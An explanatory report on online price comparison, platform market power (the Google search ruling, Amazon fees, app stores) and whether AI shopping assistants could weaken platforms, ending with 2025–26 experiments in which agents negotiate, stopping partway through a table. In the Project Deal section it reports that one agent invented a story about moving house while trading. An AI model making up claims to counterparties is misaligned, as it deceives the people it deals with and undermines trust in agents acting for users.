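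If listing were free, every seller would list and competition would push the price down to cost. Sellers would then earn nothing from listing, so they wouldn't pay to do it, and buyers wouldn't pay to see a list of identical prices. The site's owner therefore needs a listing fee high enough to keep some sellers away.

A stripped-down version of the model has two sellers, each with one home customer who values the product at 100. Production costs nothing. Both customers check the site for free and go to their home seller only if they find no offers there. Whether a seller should pay the listing fee F depends on what the rival does:

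- If the rival stays off the site, a seller that lists at 100 gets both customers and takes 200, while one that doesn't list takes 100 from its home customer.
- If the rival lists at a lower price, the seller takes nothing in either case.

Listing is worth 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival is absent. Sellers are indifferent between listing and staying out when this equals the listing fee, F, which happens if each lists with probability 1 − F/100. The site earns 2F × (1 − F/100), which is largest when F is 50.

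| Listing fee | Chance that each seller lists | Average price paid | Site's income | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 25 | 75% | 43.75 | 37.50 | 25 |
| 50 | 50% | 75.00 | 50.00 | 50 |
| 75 | 25% | 93.75 | 37.50 | 75 |

At the most profitable fee, listed prices vary between 50 and 100. Buyers pay 75 on average, less than the 100 they would pay without the site but far more than they would pay if listing were free. In Baye and Morgan's full model, too, price differences persist, all buyers use the site, and sellers pay more to list than would be best for society.

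Comparison sites that charge sellers for each sale create another problem, because sellers can add the fee to their prices. In the model in *Price Comparison Websites* (Ronayne, 2015), introducing any number of these sites raises prices for everyone, including people who never use them. The life insurance evidence suggests this is not a general rule, although it comes from the sites' first two years.

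Baye and Morgan's result might not apply to an AI assistant that visits sellers directly instead of relying on a list they pay to join, or to one whose provider charges users instead of sellers. But if the provider depends on sellers' fees and its users don't look elsewhere, it is in the gatekeeper's position and has the same reason to set the fee high.

Baye, Morgan and Scholten (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Information, Search, and Price Dispersion* and found large, lasting price differences both online and offline, even after allowing for differences in products and service. The 1990s prediction that prices would fall and converge was therefore only partly correct. Comparison lowered prices for simple products such as term life insurance, but sellers recovered some of buyers' savings through upgrades and awkward terms, and comparison sites took a share in fees.

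## How control concentrated in a few platforms, 2000 to 2025

Anyone can open a shop or a search engine on the web without permission. Even so, Google's share of general web searches in the United States rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, and to 95% on phones. Amazon became the largest online marketplace, and Apple ran the only shop for iPhone apps. People liked these companies' products, but other forces also made the companies hard to displace.

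### Network effects and the fees they allow

A marketplace becomes more useful to sellers as more buyers use it, and to buyers as more sellers do, which economists call a network effect. Suppose each buyer brings a seller $1 a year in profit, and one marketplace has 900 buyers while its rival has 100. A seller with time for only one would pay up to $800 more a year to use the larger. A seller who left alone would lose access to its buyers, so the larger marketplace can charge a much higher fee and keep its sellers. This advantage depends on buyers not checking both marketplaces. If the 900 also checked the rival, sellers could reach them there for a lower fee.

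For *How Much Is a Dollar Worth?*, Brown and Morgan (2009) sold identical coins on eBay and on Yahoo's smaller auction site. The coins sold for 20% to 70% more on eBay, where each auction attracted about two more bidders. Yahoo stopped charging its American sellers in 2005 but still had to close the site two years later.

Amazon shows how much a platform can charge once sellers need its customers. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against corporate concentration, estimated in 2023 that Amazon kept 45% of independent sellers' revenue on its American site, up from 19% in 2014. That figure includes storage and delivery, which sellers would otherwise have to buy elsewhere, so it overstates the rise in what Amazon charges for access to customers. Advertising fees are more clearly a charge for access. Amazon's advertising revenue grew from $12.6 billion in 2019 to $56.2 billion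 in 2024, and much of it came from sellers paying to appear in search results on a site where they already paid commission. Buyers can end up paying part of such fees through higher prices, as with the 10% commission in the earlier bargaining example.

### Data, scale and the price of being the default

Google's users also improve its product. The company records which results people click, how soon they return to the results page and how they reword a failed query, and uses this to rank results for the next person. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, an expert witness examined 3.7 million distinct search phrases from Google and Microsoft's Bing. People had typed 93% of them only into Google and 4.8% only into Bing. Building a rival is also expensive. Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would need to spend about $20 billion to reproduce Google's search infrastructure.

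Researchers disagree about how much the extra data helps. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses Bing's internal records to estimate how much its results improve as queries accumulate. It finds that each doubling of the number of queries brings the same small improvement. It estimates that with all of Google's data, the share of Bing's results that people click would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. This estimate rests on strong assumptions and covers only desktop computers. Bing may have more to gain on phones, where it had about 1% of searches.

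Google also paid to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the case, the company paid phone makers, network operators and browser companies more than $26 billion in 2021. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. About half of all American searches went through places these contracts covered, such as the search bar in Apple's Safari browser.

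Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021. The court found that Google had raised the price of search advertisements in steps, often of 5% to 15%, small enough for advertisers to mistake them for normal fluctuations in its auctions. Google then spent part of the profit on the next round of default contracts.

A default might work because switching is a nuisance, because people don't notice it, or because they never find out what the alternative is like. Allcott and colleagues separated these explanations in an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, whose searches they recorded through a browser extension:

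- They asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing, so the nuisance of switching was not what held people back.
- They offered a second group money, usually $10, to use the other engine for two weeks. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% accepted. When these people then had to choose again without payment, 33% stayed with Bing.
- They paid a third group $10 to switch for two days and then left them alone. Two months later, 46% of the Google users who had accepted were still using Bing. Some said they preferred it, but slightly more had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered.

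The default on Google's Chrome browser therefore protects Google mainly by ensuring that people never try Bing. Allcott and colleagues used these results to predict what different policies would do:

| Change | Bing's market share | Users' gain per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs | Up from 11% to 24% | $6 |
| Ask Chrome users to choose at installation | Up 1.3 points | Small gain |
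| Make Bing the default on every browser | Up 39 points | Loss of $73 |
| Make Bing the default, then ask users to choose later | Up about 15 points | Almost none |
| Give Bing Google's search data | Hardly changes | Hardly any |

Most people in the experiment preferred Google, which is why forcing Bing on everyone does so much harm in the model. The participants were better educated and better off than the average American, and the model leaves out effects on innovation and advertising prices. One researcher had consulted for Google in litigation, three had worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

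### App stores and self-preferencing

A company that controls how software reaches a device can charge for access even when customers are willing to buy elsewhere. Apple's standard commission on digital purchases in iPhone apps was 30%, with a lower rate of 15% for small developers from 2021. When a court ordered Apple to let developers link to outside payment pages, it allowed the links but charged 27% on those purchases, according to court filings that the law firm Steptoe describes in *United States v Google Summary and Potential Implications*. If a card company charges another 3%, the developer pays the same 30% as on a purchase inside the app. A judge held Apple in contempt over this arrangement in 2025.

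Android phones allow other app stores, but those stores struggle to attract users without apps and to attract developers without users. In 2025, an appeals court therefore upheld an order requiring Google to share its app catalogue with rival stores.

Platforms can also favour their own services over competitors', which is known as self-preferencing. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service at the top of search results and demoting rivals. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results, while the first page received about 95% of clicks. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

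*An engine not a camera* (2024) describes independent experiments on how a result's position on Google and Bing affects clicks, and relates them to the shopping case. Position mattered more for queries with many candidate results. Buyers therefore seem to rely on the platform's ranking most when they have the most offers to choose from, which is also when they could gain most from comparing them.

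### What users gained

People benefited from these platforms' services even as control concentrated. Many of the services were free, so national statistics based on prices captured little of their value. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans whether they would give up a type of service for a year in return for a stated sum. They varied the sum to find the amount at which half would accept, which in 2017 was $17,530 for all search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $322 for social media.

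Those choices were hypothetical. In a separate experiment on Facebook, the researchers paid some participants and checked that they stayed off the site. The median user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month.

Online shopping also gave buyers access to obscure books that ordinary shops did not stock. *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2003) estimated that this access was worth $731 million to $1.03 billion to American buyers in 2000, seven to ten times what they gained from lower online book prices. Studies that measure only prices, including most of the early ones on shopping agents, therefore miss a large part of what buyers gained from the internet.

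The surveys measure how much worse off people would be without a service, but not how the gains are divided or what a more competitive market would have offered. The $17,530 figure is for losing every search engine at once, whereas Google's power over a user depends on how much worse the next best search engine is. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median Chrome user would want $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, or about $83 a year. The two studies used different methods and samples, but a gap this wide suggests that nearly all the value comes from having web search at all, rather than from having Google's.

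Asking people one at a time what a service is worth to them also gives misleading results when the service has network effects. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month while their friends stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. A standard survey asks only the first question, so it would count TikTok as a benefit to people who wished it did not exist.

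The surveys also leave out the personal data users give up and what they pay indirectly through the prices of advertised goods. Still, the $6 a year in Allcott's table is a serious challenge to the view that Google's dominance directly harms searchers a great deal. If the harm is large, most of it must come through advertising prices or the lack of better products that could have been built.

### The Google search ruling

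In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly through contracts that made its search engine the default. In September 2025 he barred Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The order, which lasts six years, lets Google keep Chrome. It does not require Google to show users a choice of search engines or prohibit it from favoring its own products.

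Google may also keep paying for default placement as long as the contracts are not exclusive. Mehta accepted that banning the payments could open up the market, but thought a ban might backfire. Apple and others would probably keep Google as the default anyway because their customers preferred it, and Google would save billions. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said losing the money could put Firefox out of business. Phone makers and network operators warned that phones could become more expensive. A commentary in Tech Policy Press objected that allowing the payments left the conduct at the centre of the case largely untouched.

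Apple has the bargaining power to get $20 billion from Google because it can offer hundreds of millions of users at once and threaten to take them elsewhere. Those users generate the revenue but take no part in the negotiation, and they share in the payment only if device makers pass some of it on through lower prices or better products.

Generative AI heavily influenced the remedies, although it had barely come up in the 2023 trial. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Mehta noted the hundreds of billions of dollars flowing into AI and hoped that new companies with better products could outbid Google for default positions. He extended the data-sharing order to AI companies, since chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines. Chatbots also depend on search engines for current facts.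 OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search results for this purpose, and Google had refused.

In December, another *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Columbia settled the details. Default contracts must end after one year so that rivals can bid regularly. Google had wanted to remain free to license Google Maps only to phone makers that also installed Gemini, but Mehta refused to let it repeat with AI what it had done with search. The order covers AI products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. A general assistant qualifies, but a program that only negotiates prices or places orders might not.

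Both sides appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state enforcers warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the whole finding reversed and argues that it competed on merit. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

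American courts have been reluctant to go further and break up large technology companies. By September 2026 federal enforcers had failed in all three of their attempts to do so, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Monopolisation trials against Amazon and Apple were still to come.

### How the four predictions turned out

The prediction that **prices would fall and converge** was partly right. Comparison shopping lowered the prices of some simple products, such as life insurance, but sellers still charged different prices. Platform fees then added to sellers' costs.

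Online travel agencies, app stores and marketplaces took the place of the many high-street travel agents and record shops that closed, so the prediction that middlemen would disappear was wrong. Intermediaries did not take a smaller cut either, as Amazon's fees show.

The prediction that small producers would gain ground was right about access to customers but wrong about market share. Independent sellers reached customers across the country through Amazon, though on terms that the company could change. Their share of the goods sold there rose from 3% in 1999 to 58% in 2018, by Amazon's own count. But in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found that the four largest firms' average share of sales in American retail industries rose from about 15% in 1982 to about 30% in 2012. Online shopping cannot have caused most of that rise,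 because it was only about 5% of retail in 2012.

Users mostly did not control their own software and data. They could change much of their software, but few did. In a study that Google ran in 2020, more than half of American iPhone users were unsure which search engine Safari used. The Open Profiling Standard for personal data never caught on, and Google kept 18 months of a user's search history unless the user changed the setting.

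### Which causes carry over to assistants

Defaults are likely to matter for assistants too, since people who are satisfied with the one on their phone may never try another. By early 2025 Google had agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to distribute or promote Gemini. The AI search company Perplexity also had its app preinstalled on new Motorola phones, but it was not on the home screen and users could not activate it by voice. Yet OpenAI, which made neither a phone nor a major browser, calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the American chatbot market in December 2024. A strong new product can apparently succeed without being the default while people are still forming habits.

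People may find it harder to leave an assistant than a search engine because of the data it holds about them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching search engines is close to zero. But an assistant can spend years learning its user's sizes, budget and dislikes, and Kapoor and colleagues expect this knowledge to lock users in. A rule that lets people take the assistant's memory with them when they switch would address this directly, whereas sharing Google's search data with competitors would not.

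Control of distribution also carries over to assistants, because an assistant needs the operating system's permission to do much on a phone. Google's Android includes a service called AICore that runs a small version of Gemini on the device. Other AI companies can arrange access to the same chips, but an expert witness in the Google case said that phone makers might not want to install a second such service.

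Network effects may be weaker for AI assistants than for marketplaces, which are useless with only one user. An assistant can compare insurance quotes for its owner even if nobody else has one. New assistant companies can also raise money far more easily than new companies could in search, which investors had long avoided. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025. However, Kapoor and colleagues warn that providers could create network effects by designing their agents to work best with other agents from the same company.

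## Why economists expect assistants to weaken platforms, and why they may not

Marketplaces became powerful partly because buyers and sellers had trouble finding and dealing with each other elsewhere. If assistants did that work, sellers would have less reason to pay for a place on Amazon or Expedia, and users might get some of the savings. Two groups of researchers made this argument in 2025 and also gave reasons it might be wrong. Both groups had industry ties. Rothschild and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which has its own assistant, Copilot. Andrey Fradkin, who wrote *The Coasean Singularity?* with Shahidi and colleagues, worked at Amazon.

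### Dealing with sellers directly

Someone who wants a new tax preparer has to explain their finances again, and may stay with the old one to avoid it. Rothschild and colleagues think that such effort keeps people with businesses and platforms they would otherwise leave. Online forms and phone menus often just shift the work to the customer. An assistant could pass on the details in seconds, and the business could have its own agent to answer. In principle, the assistant and the agent could then arrange a purchase or a hotel booking without a marketplace.

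Few agents could do this in 2025. Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie worked inside one company's service, and other agents had no way to contact them. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could visit many businesses, but mostly by clicking through web pages built for people. If a caterer's website has only a contact form, the agent can fill it in, but a person still has to write back.

Suppose a marketplace takes 15 from the sale of a lamp. The buyer and seller would save the 15 by dealing directly, but the buyer would have to spend effort worth 12 finding and checking the seller, and would lose a refund guarantee worth 5. That adds up to 17, so the sale stays on the marketplace. If an assistant cuts the effort to 1, the total falls to 6. The marketplace then has to lower its fee to about 6 or lose the sale, and the buyer and seller share the other 9.

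The marketplace in this example can still charge something because its guarantee has value. Rothschild and colleagues likewise expect platforms to remain useful for finding and vetting businesses and for settling disputes. But they think platforms would have to compete much harder, and would make less profit, once users could switch easily. Fees are therefore a good test of the argument. If most shops had agents that any assistant could contact, and marketplaces still charged sellers as much as before, then the marketplaces' power did not come from the effort of communicating.

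### Cheaper searching, communicating and contracting

*The Coasean Singularity?* takes its name from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market shape how firms organise themselves. These costs include learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do much of this work very cheaply. The electronic markets hypothesis of 1987 used similar reasoning, but mainly about how firms buy from each other.

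Some economists think people will first use agents for large, unfamiliar decisions where many already pay a human to help. A family may buy a home once a decade, while the seller's estate agent sells homes every week. An assistant that has learned from millions of transactions could narrow that gap in experience. It could also bargain for much longer than a person would, for example by negotiating with dozens of landlords from January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027. Assistants could also help with contracts that people tend to choose badly. Phone companies profit from customers who misjudge how much they will use their phones, and an assistant with access to a customer's old bills could pick a better plan.

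Shahidi and colleagues are less certain that prices will fall, because price differences persisted even after the internet made comparison easier. One explanation they offer is that people's time becomes more valuable as they become more productive, so they give up more by spending an hour comparing offers. Assistants avoid this problem because they use computing power instead of the user's time.

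If an assistant finds its user a better match, the seller may also be able to raise the price by as much as the match has improved, leaving the user no better off. Suppose a buyer values one jacket at 100 and a second at 95, and the second sells for 60. The second jacket would leave the buyer 35 better off, so the seller of the first can charge up to 65. If an assistant then finds a jacket worth 120 to this buyer, and its seller knows that, the seller can charge 85, and the buyer is again only 35 better off. The better match creates 20 of extra surplus, and the seller gets all of it.

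The seller can do this only if it can tell how much the buyer wants the jacket. Users may tell an assistant a great deal about their tastes, so the outcome depends heavily on what the assistant passes on to the seller. Formal models of these markets also give mixed results. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), assistants help consumers at the platform's expense in some cases and do the reverse in others.

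Phone and insurance contracts offer a relatively clear test of the more hopeful view. If people with assistants ended up on plans that suited them no better than before, easier transactions would not have had the effect Shahidi and colleagues expect.

### Open and closed systems

Even if two agents can communicate, the companies that run them may not allow it. Rothschild and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In a "web of agents", any assistant could contact any business, much as any browser can open any website. In "agentic walled gardens", a few large companies would offer free assistants but decide whom those assistants could deal with. Meta moved toward walled gardens in March 2025, when it gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free agents that only users of its own platforms could reach.

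In the lamp example, a closed system keeps the cost of reaching an outside seller at 12, so the company that runs it can charge up to 17 for a sale, as the marketplace could before assistants existed.

Closed systems also have advantages for users. Their owners can keep out fraudulent businesses, publish ratings and compensate people when an agent makes a mistake. An open web would need standards that many companies and governments agree on, and some way to establish trust between strangers' agents.

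Shahidi and colleagues add a distinction about who supplies the assistant. A "bring-your-own" agent goes with its user from one site to another. A "bowling-shoe" agent, like the rented shoes at a bowling alley, belongs to the place where the customer uses it. They describe these trade-offs:

| | Bring-your-own agent | Platform's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing rival platforms | Can do so | May ignore offers elsewhere |
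| Platform's data and tools | Only what the platform opens to outsiders | Full access |
| Cost and effort for the user | Setup and perhaps a subscription | Little |
| Main risk | The platform slows it down or shuts it out | Steering and lock-in |

Users do not necessarily control everything about a "bring-your-own" agent. Few people will build their own, so most will get one from a company such as OpenAI or Google. The agent may be independent of Amazon but still have a shadow principal in the company that provides it.

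In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a published discussion of the chapter, Rothschild predicts that bring-your-own agents will win because a shop's agent serves the shop. He expects them to connect directly to businesses' own agents rather than keep clicking through websites made for people, a practice businesses dislike and are already restricting. But he also explains that platforms could prevent this by limiting which agents can communicate, which would keep switching difficult even after technology has made the conversation itself almost free. He thinks closed systems remain the norm because they are less risky for the people and companies involved.

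Rothschild also disputes the chapter's account of where agents will matter most. He describes three stages: agents first help with single tasks, then people spend the time saved on other parts of their work, and finally businesses redesign the whole process around agents. Large decisions such as buying a home fit the first two stages. In the third, he expects agents to make huge numbers of purchases too small for a person to bother with, such as paying less than a cent for part of an article. Such purchases could weaken platforms that sell subscriptions to large bundles, but only if agents can pay many different suppliers.

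He also objects to judging agents against a perfect adviser. An assistant that finds the fourth-best of 200 offers has still helped someone who would have looked at only two. He notes that mistakes become more serious when the assistant can also negotiate and pay.

Websites have reasons besides market power to keep outside agents away. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports that platforms have said an agent answering one person's query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. Agents that read only a page's code may never load its advertisements, so the site pays for the extra traffic and earns nothing from it. Rinehart (2026) reports in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* that Amazon and eBay have already changed their rules to keep such agents out.

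Closed systems would be less of a threat if large platforms admitted outside assistants on the same terms as their own, or if many users left closed assistants for open ones. If sites began admitting agents once the agents paid for the traffic they caused, that would suggest that cost had been the main obstacle.

### What happens when asking is free

An assistant can send hundreds of enquiries, but somebody has to answer them. Suppose a plumber spends 15 minutes on each quote. If every customer asks three plumbers, each plumber writes about three quotes per job won, which takes 45 minutes. If assistants ask thirty plumbers, each job won requires about seven and a half hours of quoting. Economists call this congestion. Each customer gains by asking one more plumber, but together their requests take so much time that plumbers will charge for quotes, raise their prices or ignore strangers.

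So far, the best evidence comes from hiring, where language models have already made applications almost effortless to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects. Before language models, an application one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish, and employers gave it much less weight.

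Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market without this signal. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5% and workers' surplus by 4%, while employers gained slightly because lower wages made up for weaker hires. Total surplus fell by only 1%, so the main effect was to move work and income away from the most able workers. Galdin and Silbert deliberately left out other effects of AI, such as making workers more productive.

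Employers can cause the same problem. Wiles and Horton, in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, describe a field experiment on an online job market that offered some employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they did not make more hires. The additional posts wasted applicants' time because they came from employers who were less serious about hiring.

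Congestion may make platforms more important. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), employers on Freelancer.com responded to AI-written cover letters by paying more attention to a worker's past jobs on the site. Workers who leave the site may have to build a new record elsewhere, which gives them a reason to stay. But this record is a poor substitute for the signal that cover letters used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers can see about a worker apart from the application, including reputation on the site, explains only about 3% of the differences in ability.

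Congestion may be less of a problem in shopping than in hiring because sellers can automate their replies. A plumber's agent could price a standard repair in seconds, though an unusual repair would still need a visit. Congestion would not be much of an obstacle if sellers kept answering as enquiries multiplied and buyers still found suitable sellers.

### Checking who is behind an agent

Sellers also need to know whom they are dealing with, because one person could use fifty agents to claim a new-customer discount fifty times. A platform can require everyone to log in, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that people can start an agent after logging in, or open another account if the platform bans them. An open alternative is to prove that each account belongs to a different human. The World Foundation does this by scanning people's irises, but such a system is of limited use until a great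 many people join.

Sites can also charge for requests. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, now lets them charge AI agents for reading their pages. At one cent per request, a household comparing thirty offers would pay 30 cents, while someone sending a million requests would pay $10,000. The fee discourages abuse without requiring anyone to identify themselves, but makes comparison shopping slightly more expensive.

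A small shop that cannot check identities itself may rely on a large platform to do it, which would give the platform another source of power. This concern would fade if small shops widely adopted an identity system that no platform controlled.

### Pooling the buying power of millions

Large companies often pay less because losing their business would hurt a supplier badly. The economist J. K. Galbraith called this "countervailing power" in 1952, citing a national grocery chain that won discounts from food producers. In *Fueling Concentration*, Agranat and Gal (2025) argue that assistants could give households similar power. When many people let one assistant do their shopping, its provider decides where a great deal of money goes.

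Suppose two companies each make similar kettles for 20 and sell them for 30. A single buyer who threatens to switch puts only 10 of profit at risk, too little to be worth a salesperson's time. But suppose a provider's users buy a million kettles a year, half from each company, giving each a profit of 5 million. If the provider offers the whole million to the lower bidder, a company that wins at 26 would make 6 million, while the loser would make nothing from these users. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to bid below 30. If the bidding stops at 24, the provider has won a discount of 6 per kettle.

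The provider gets this discount because it can move its users' purchases from one maker to the other. Being large is not enough. *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (Ellison and Snyder, 2010) compared what American buyers paid for antibiotics in the early 1990s. Drugstores mostly have to supply what the doctor prescribed, and big chains paid the same as independent shops when only one company made a drug and at most 2% less when there was some competition.

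Hospitals, which can tell their doctors which drugs to prescribe, paid about 8% less than drugstores for patented drugs and 33% less for branded drugs whose patents had expired. Hospitals differ from drugstores in other ways too, but size is unlikely to explain the gap because the largest drugstore chains were far bigger than most hospital groups. Ellison and Snyder cite a British study of groceries with a similar pattern. Large supermarkets got discounts on store-brand goods, for which they could easily switch suppliers, but not on suppliers' own brands.

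Agranat and Gal think an assistant pools its users' bargaining power even if each of them gives it different instructions. The evidence on drugs suggests that this is too optimistic. An assistant whose users all insist on particular brands is like a drugstore, which has to supply the drug that was prescribed. To get the kind of discount a hospital gets, users would have to let the assistant choose the brand, and some would end up with a product they like less.

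The same limit applies to bargaining across products. Agranat and Gal imagine an assistant that represents 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, and uses all of this business to put pressure on a retailer such as Target. The pressure works only if those users are willing to shop elsewhere. If an assistant with 50 million users got no lower prices on the same products than one with 50,000, pooling purchases would not be adding to users' bargaining power.

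### Who keeps the discount

Winning a discount does not oblige the provider to pass it on. It could keep the money as a fee or a rebate from the manufacturer, as long as its users would do no better with another assistant. In the kettle example, the provider pays 24. If users know what other assistants offer and can switch freely, the split depends on the best price they could get elsewhere:

| Best price elsewhere | Most the provider can keep | Least the user saves |
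|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 25 | 1 | 5 |

Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, reviews the research on large buyers and concludes that it is unclear whether their discounts reach consumers. In some models, consumers pay higher prices when retailers have more power.

Agranat and Gal also warn that pooling could lead to concentration. A larger assistant gets better prices, which attract more users and lead to still better prices. Smaller assistants fall behind even if their technology is just as good. This would change the split in the table. If a rival loses so many users that its price rises from 25 to 28, the largest provider can keep 4 per kettle instead of 1 without losing any users. Users would benefit most while several large assistants were competing for them, and might lose much of the gain once one dominated.

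Competition law may do little to stop this. Target would find it very hard to refuse an assistant that represents a quarter of its customers, but Agranat and Gal note that 25% is well below the share at which monopoly rules usually apply. The users have not conspired either, since each chose the assistant with the best prices. Agranat and Gal therefore suggest making it easier for new assistants to enter the market and limiting how much buying power any single assistant can combine, though they admit the limit would be difficult to enforce.

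How strongly the largest assistant attracts users depends on whether discounts keep growing with size. If five million users are enough to get kettles for 24, an assistant with fifty million has no advantage on price. Ellison and Snyder's results suggest this, because the ability to switch suppliers mattered far more than size, and a medium-sized assistant can switch too. But drugstore chains and independent shops are only a rough guide to software that buys thousands of kinds of goods at once. The case for expecting concentration would be much weaker if medium-sized assistants matched the largest one's prices and kept their users.

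## What happens when agents negotiate with agents: experiments of 2025 and 2026

Assistants can weaken platforms and win discounts only if they bargain and choose well. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested whether they do by letting language models trade with each other. Most of these markets were simulations, but in one, agents sold people's actual belongings.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

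Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 for 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging service, and nobody could step in or approve a purchase. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

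Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one whose deals were honored, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants did not know about the difference. Because the same item could be offered by Opus in one run and Haiku in another, Anthropic could separate the effect of the model from the quality of the goods.

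For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20 (the median was $12). People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In the most striking case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and for $65 when Opus was.

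Participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. They also ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. The sample is too small to rule out that people see some difference, but it evidently wasn't obvious. It would be even harder to see in an ordinary market, where the owner of the bike would get $38 and never learn about the $65.

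Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference. Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the effect shrank to about $1 and could easily have been chance. Buyers who wanted a tough negotiator paid no less than other buyers.

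The setting was unusually friendly. The traders were volunteers who worked for the company that made the models and were spending its money, and no business was trying to profit from them. Agents also chose which deals to pursue, so if Opus agents found better opportunities, the price effects partly reflect that rather than haggling skill. Some agents made mistakes that people would mind more if they were paying. One bought its user a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned, and another made up a story about moving house. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

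### Why the seller's model can matter more than the buyer's

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an experiment closer to ordinary shopping. Buyer agents haggled with shop agents over 100 products with list prices. The researchers compared nine models and gave the buyers five budget levels, from below what the shop had paid for the product to above its list price.

The choice of model mattered far more for the shop than for the customer. Across the models, the gap between the best and worst results was 14.9% when the seller's model changed and 2.6% when the buyer's did. Some of the pairings show what happened. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model in this group and GPT-3.5 a weak one:

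| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from list price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |

In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers. The effect on sellers was a similar share of the price in both experiments, but it is unclear why a weak model cost buyers around 2% in one and 12% in the other.

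One likely reason is that the list price limited how much a buyer could lose. A strong seller gave even a strong buyer only 6.1% off, so a weak buyer that paid full price would have lost only 6.1% of the list price, while a weak seller could give away its whole margin. The buyer's loss was small relative to the price, but GPT-3.5 still missed about half of the available discount. Second-hand goods sold in an office have no list price to limit the buyer's loss.

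The strength of the other side matters too, as the wholesale negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, show. There was no list price in these negotiations. Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its smaller sibling, GPT-5-mini, and measured the buyer's share of the surplus:

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
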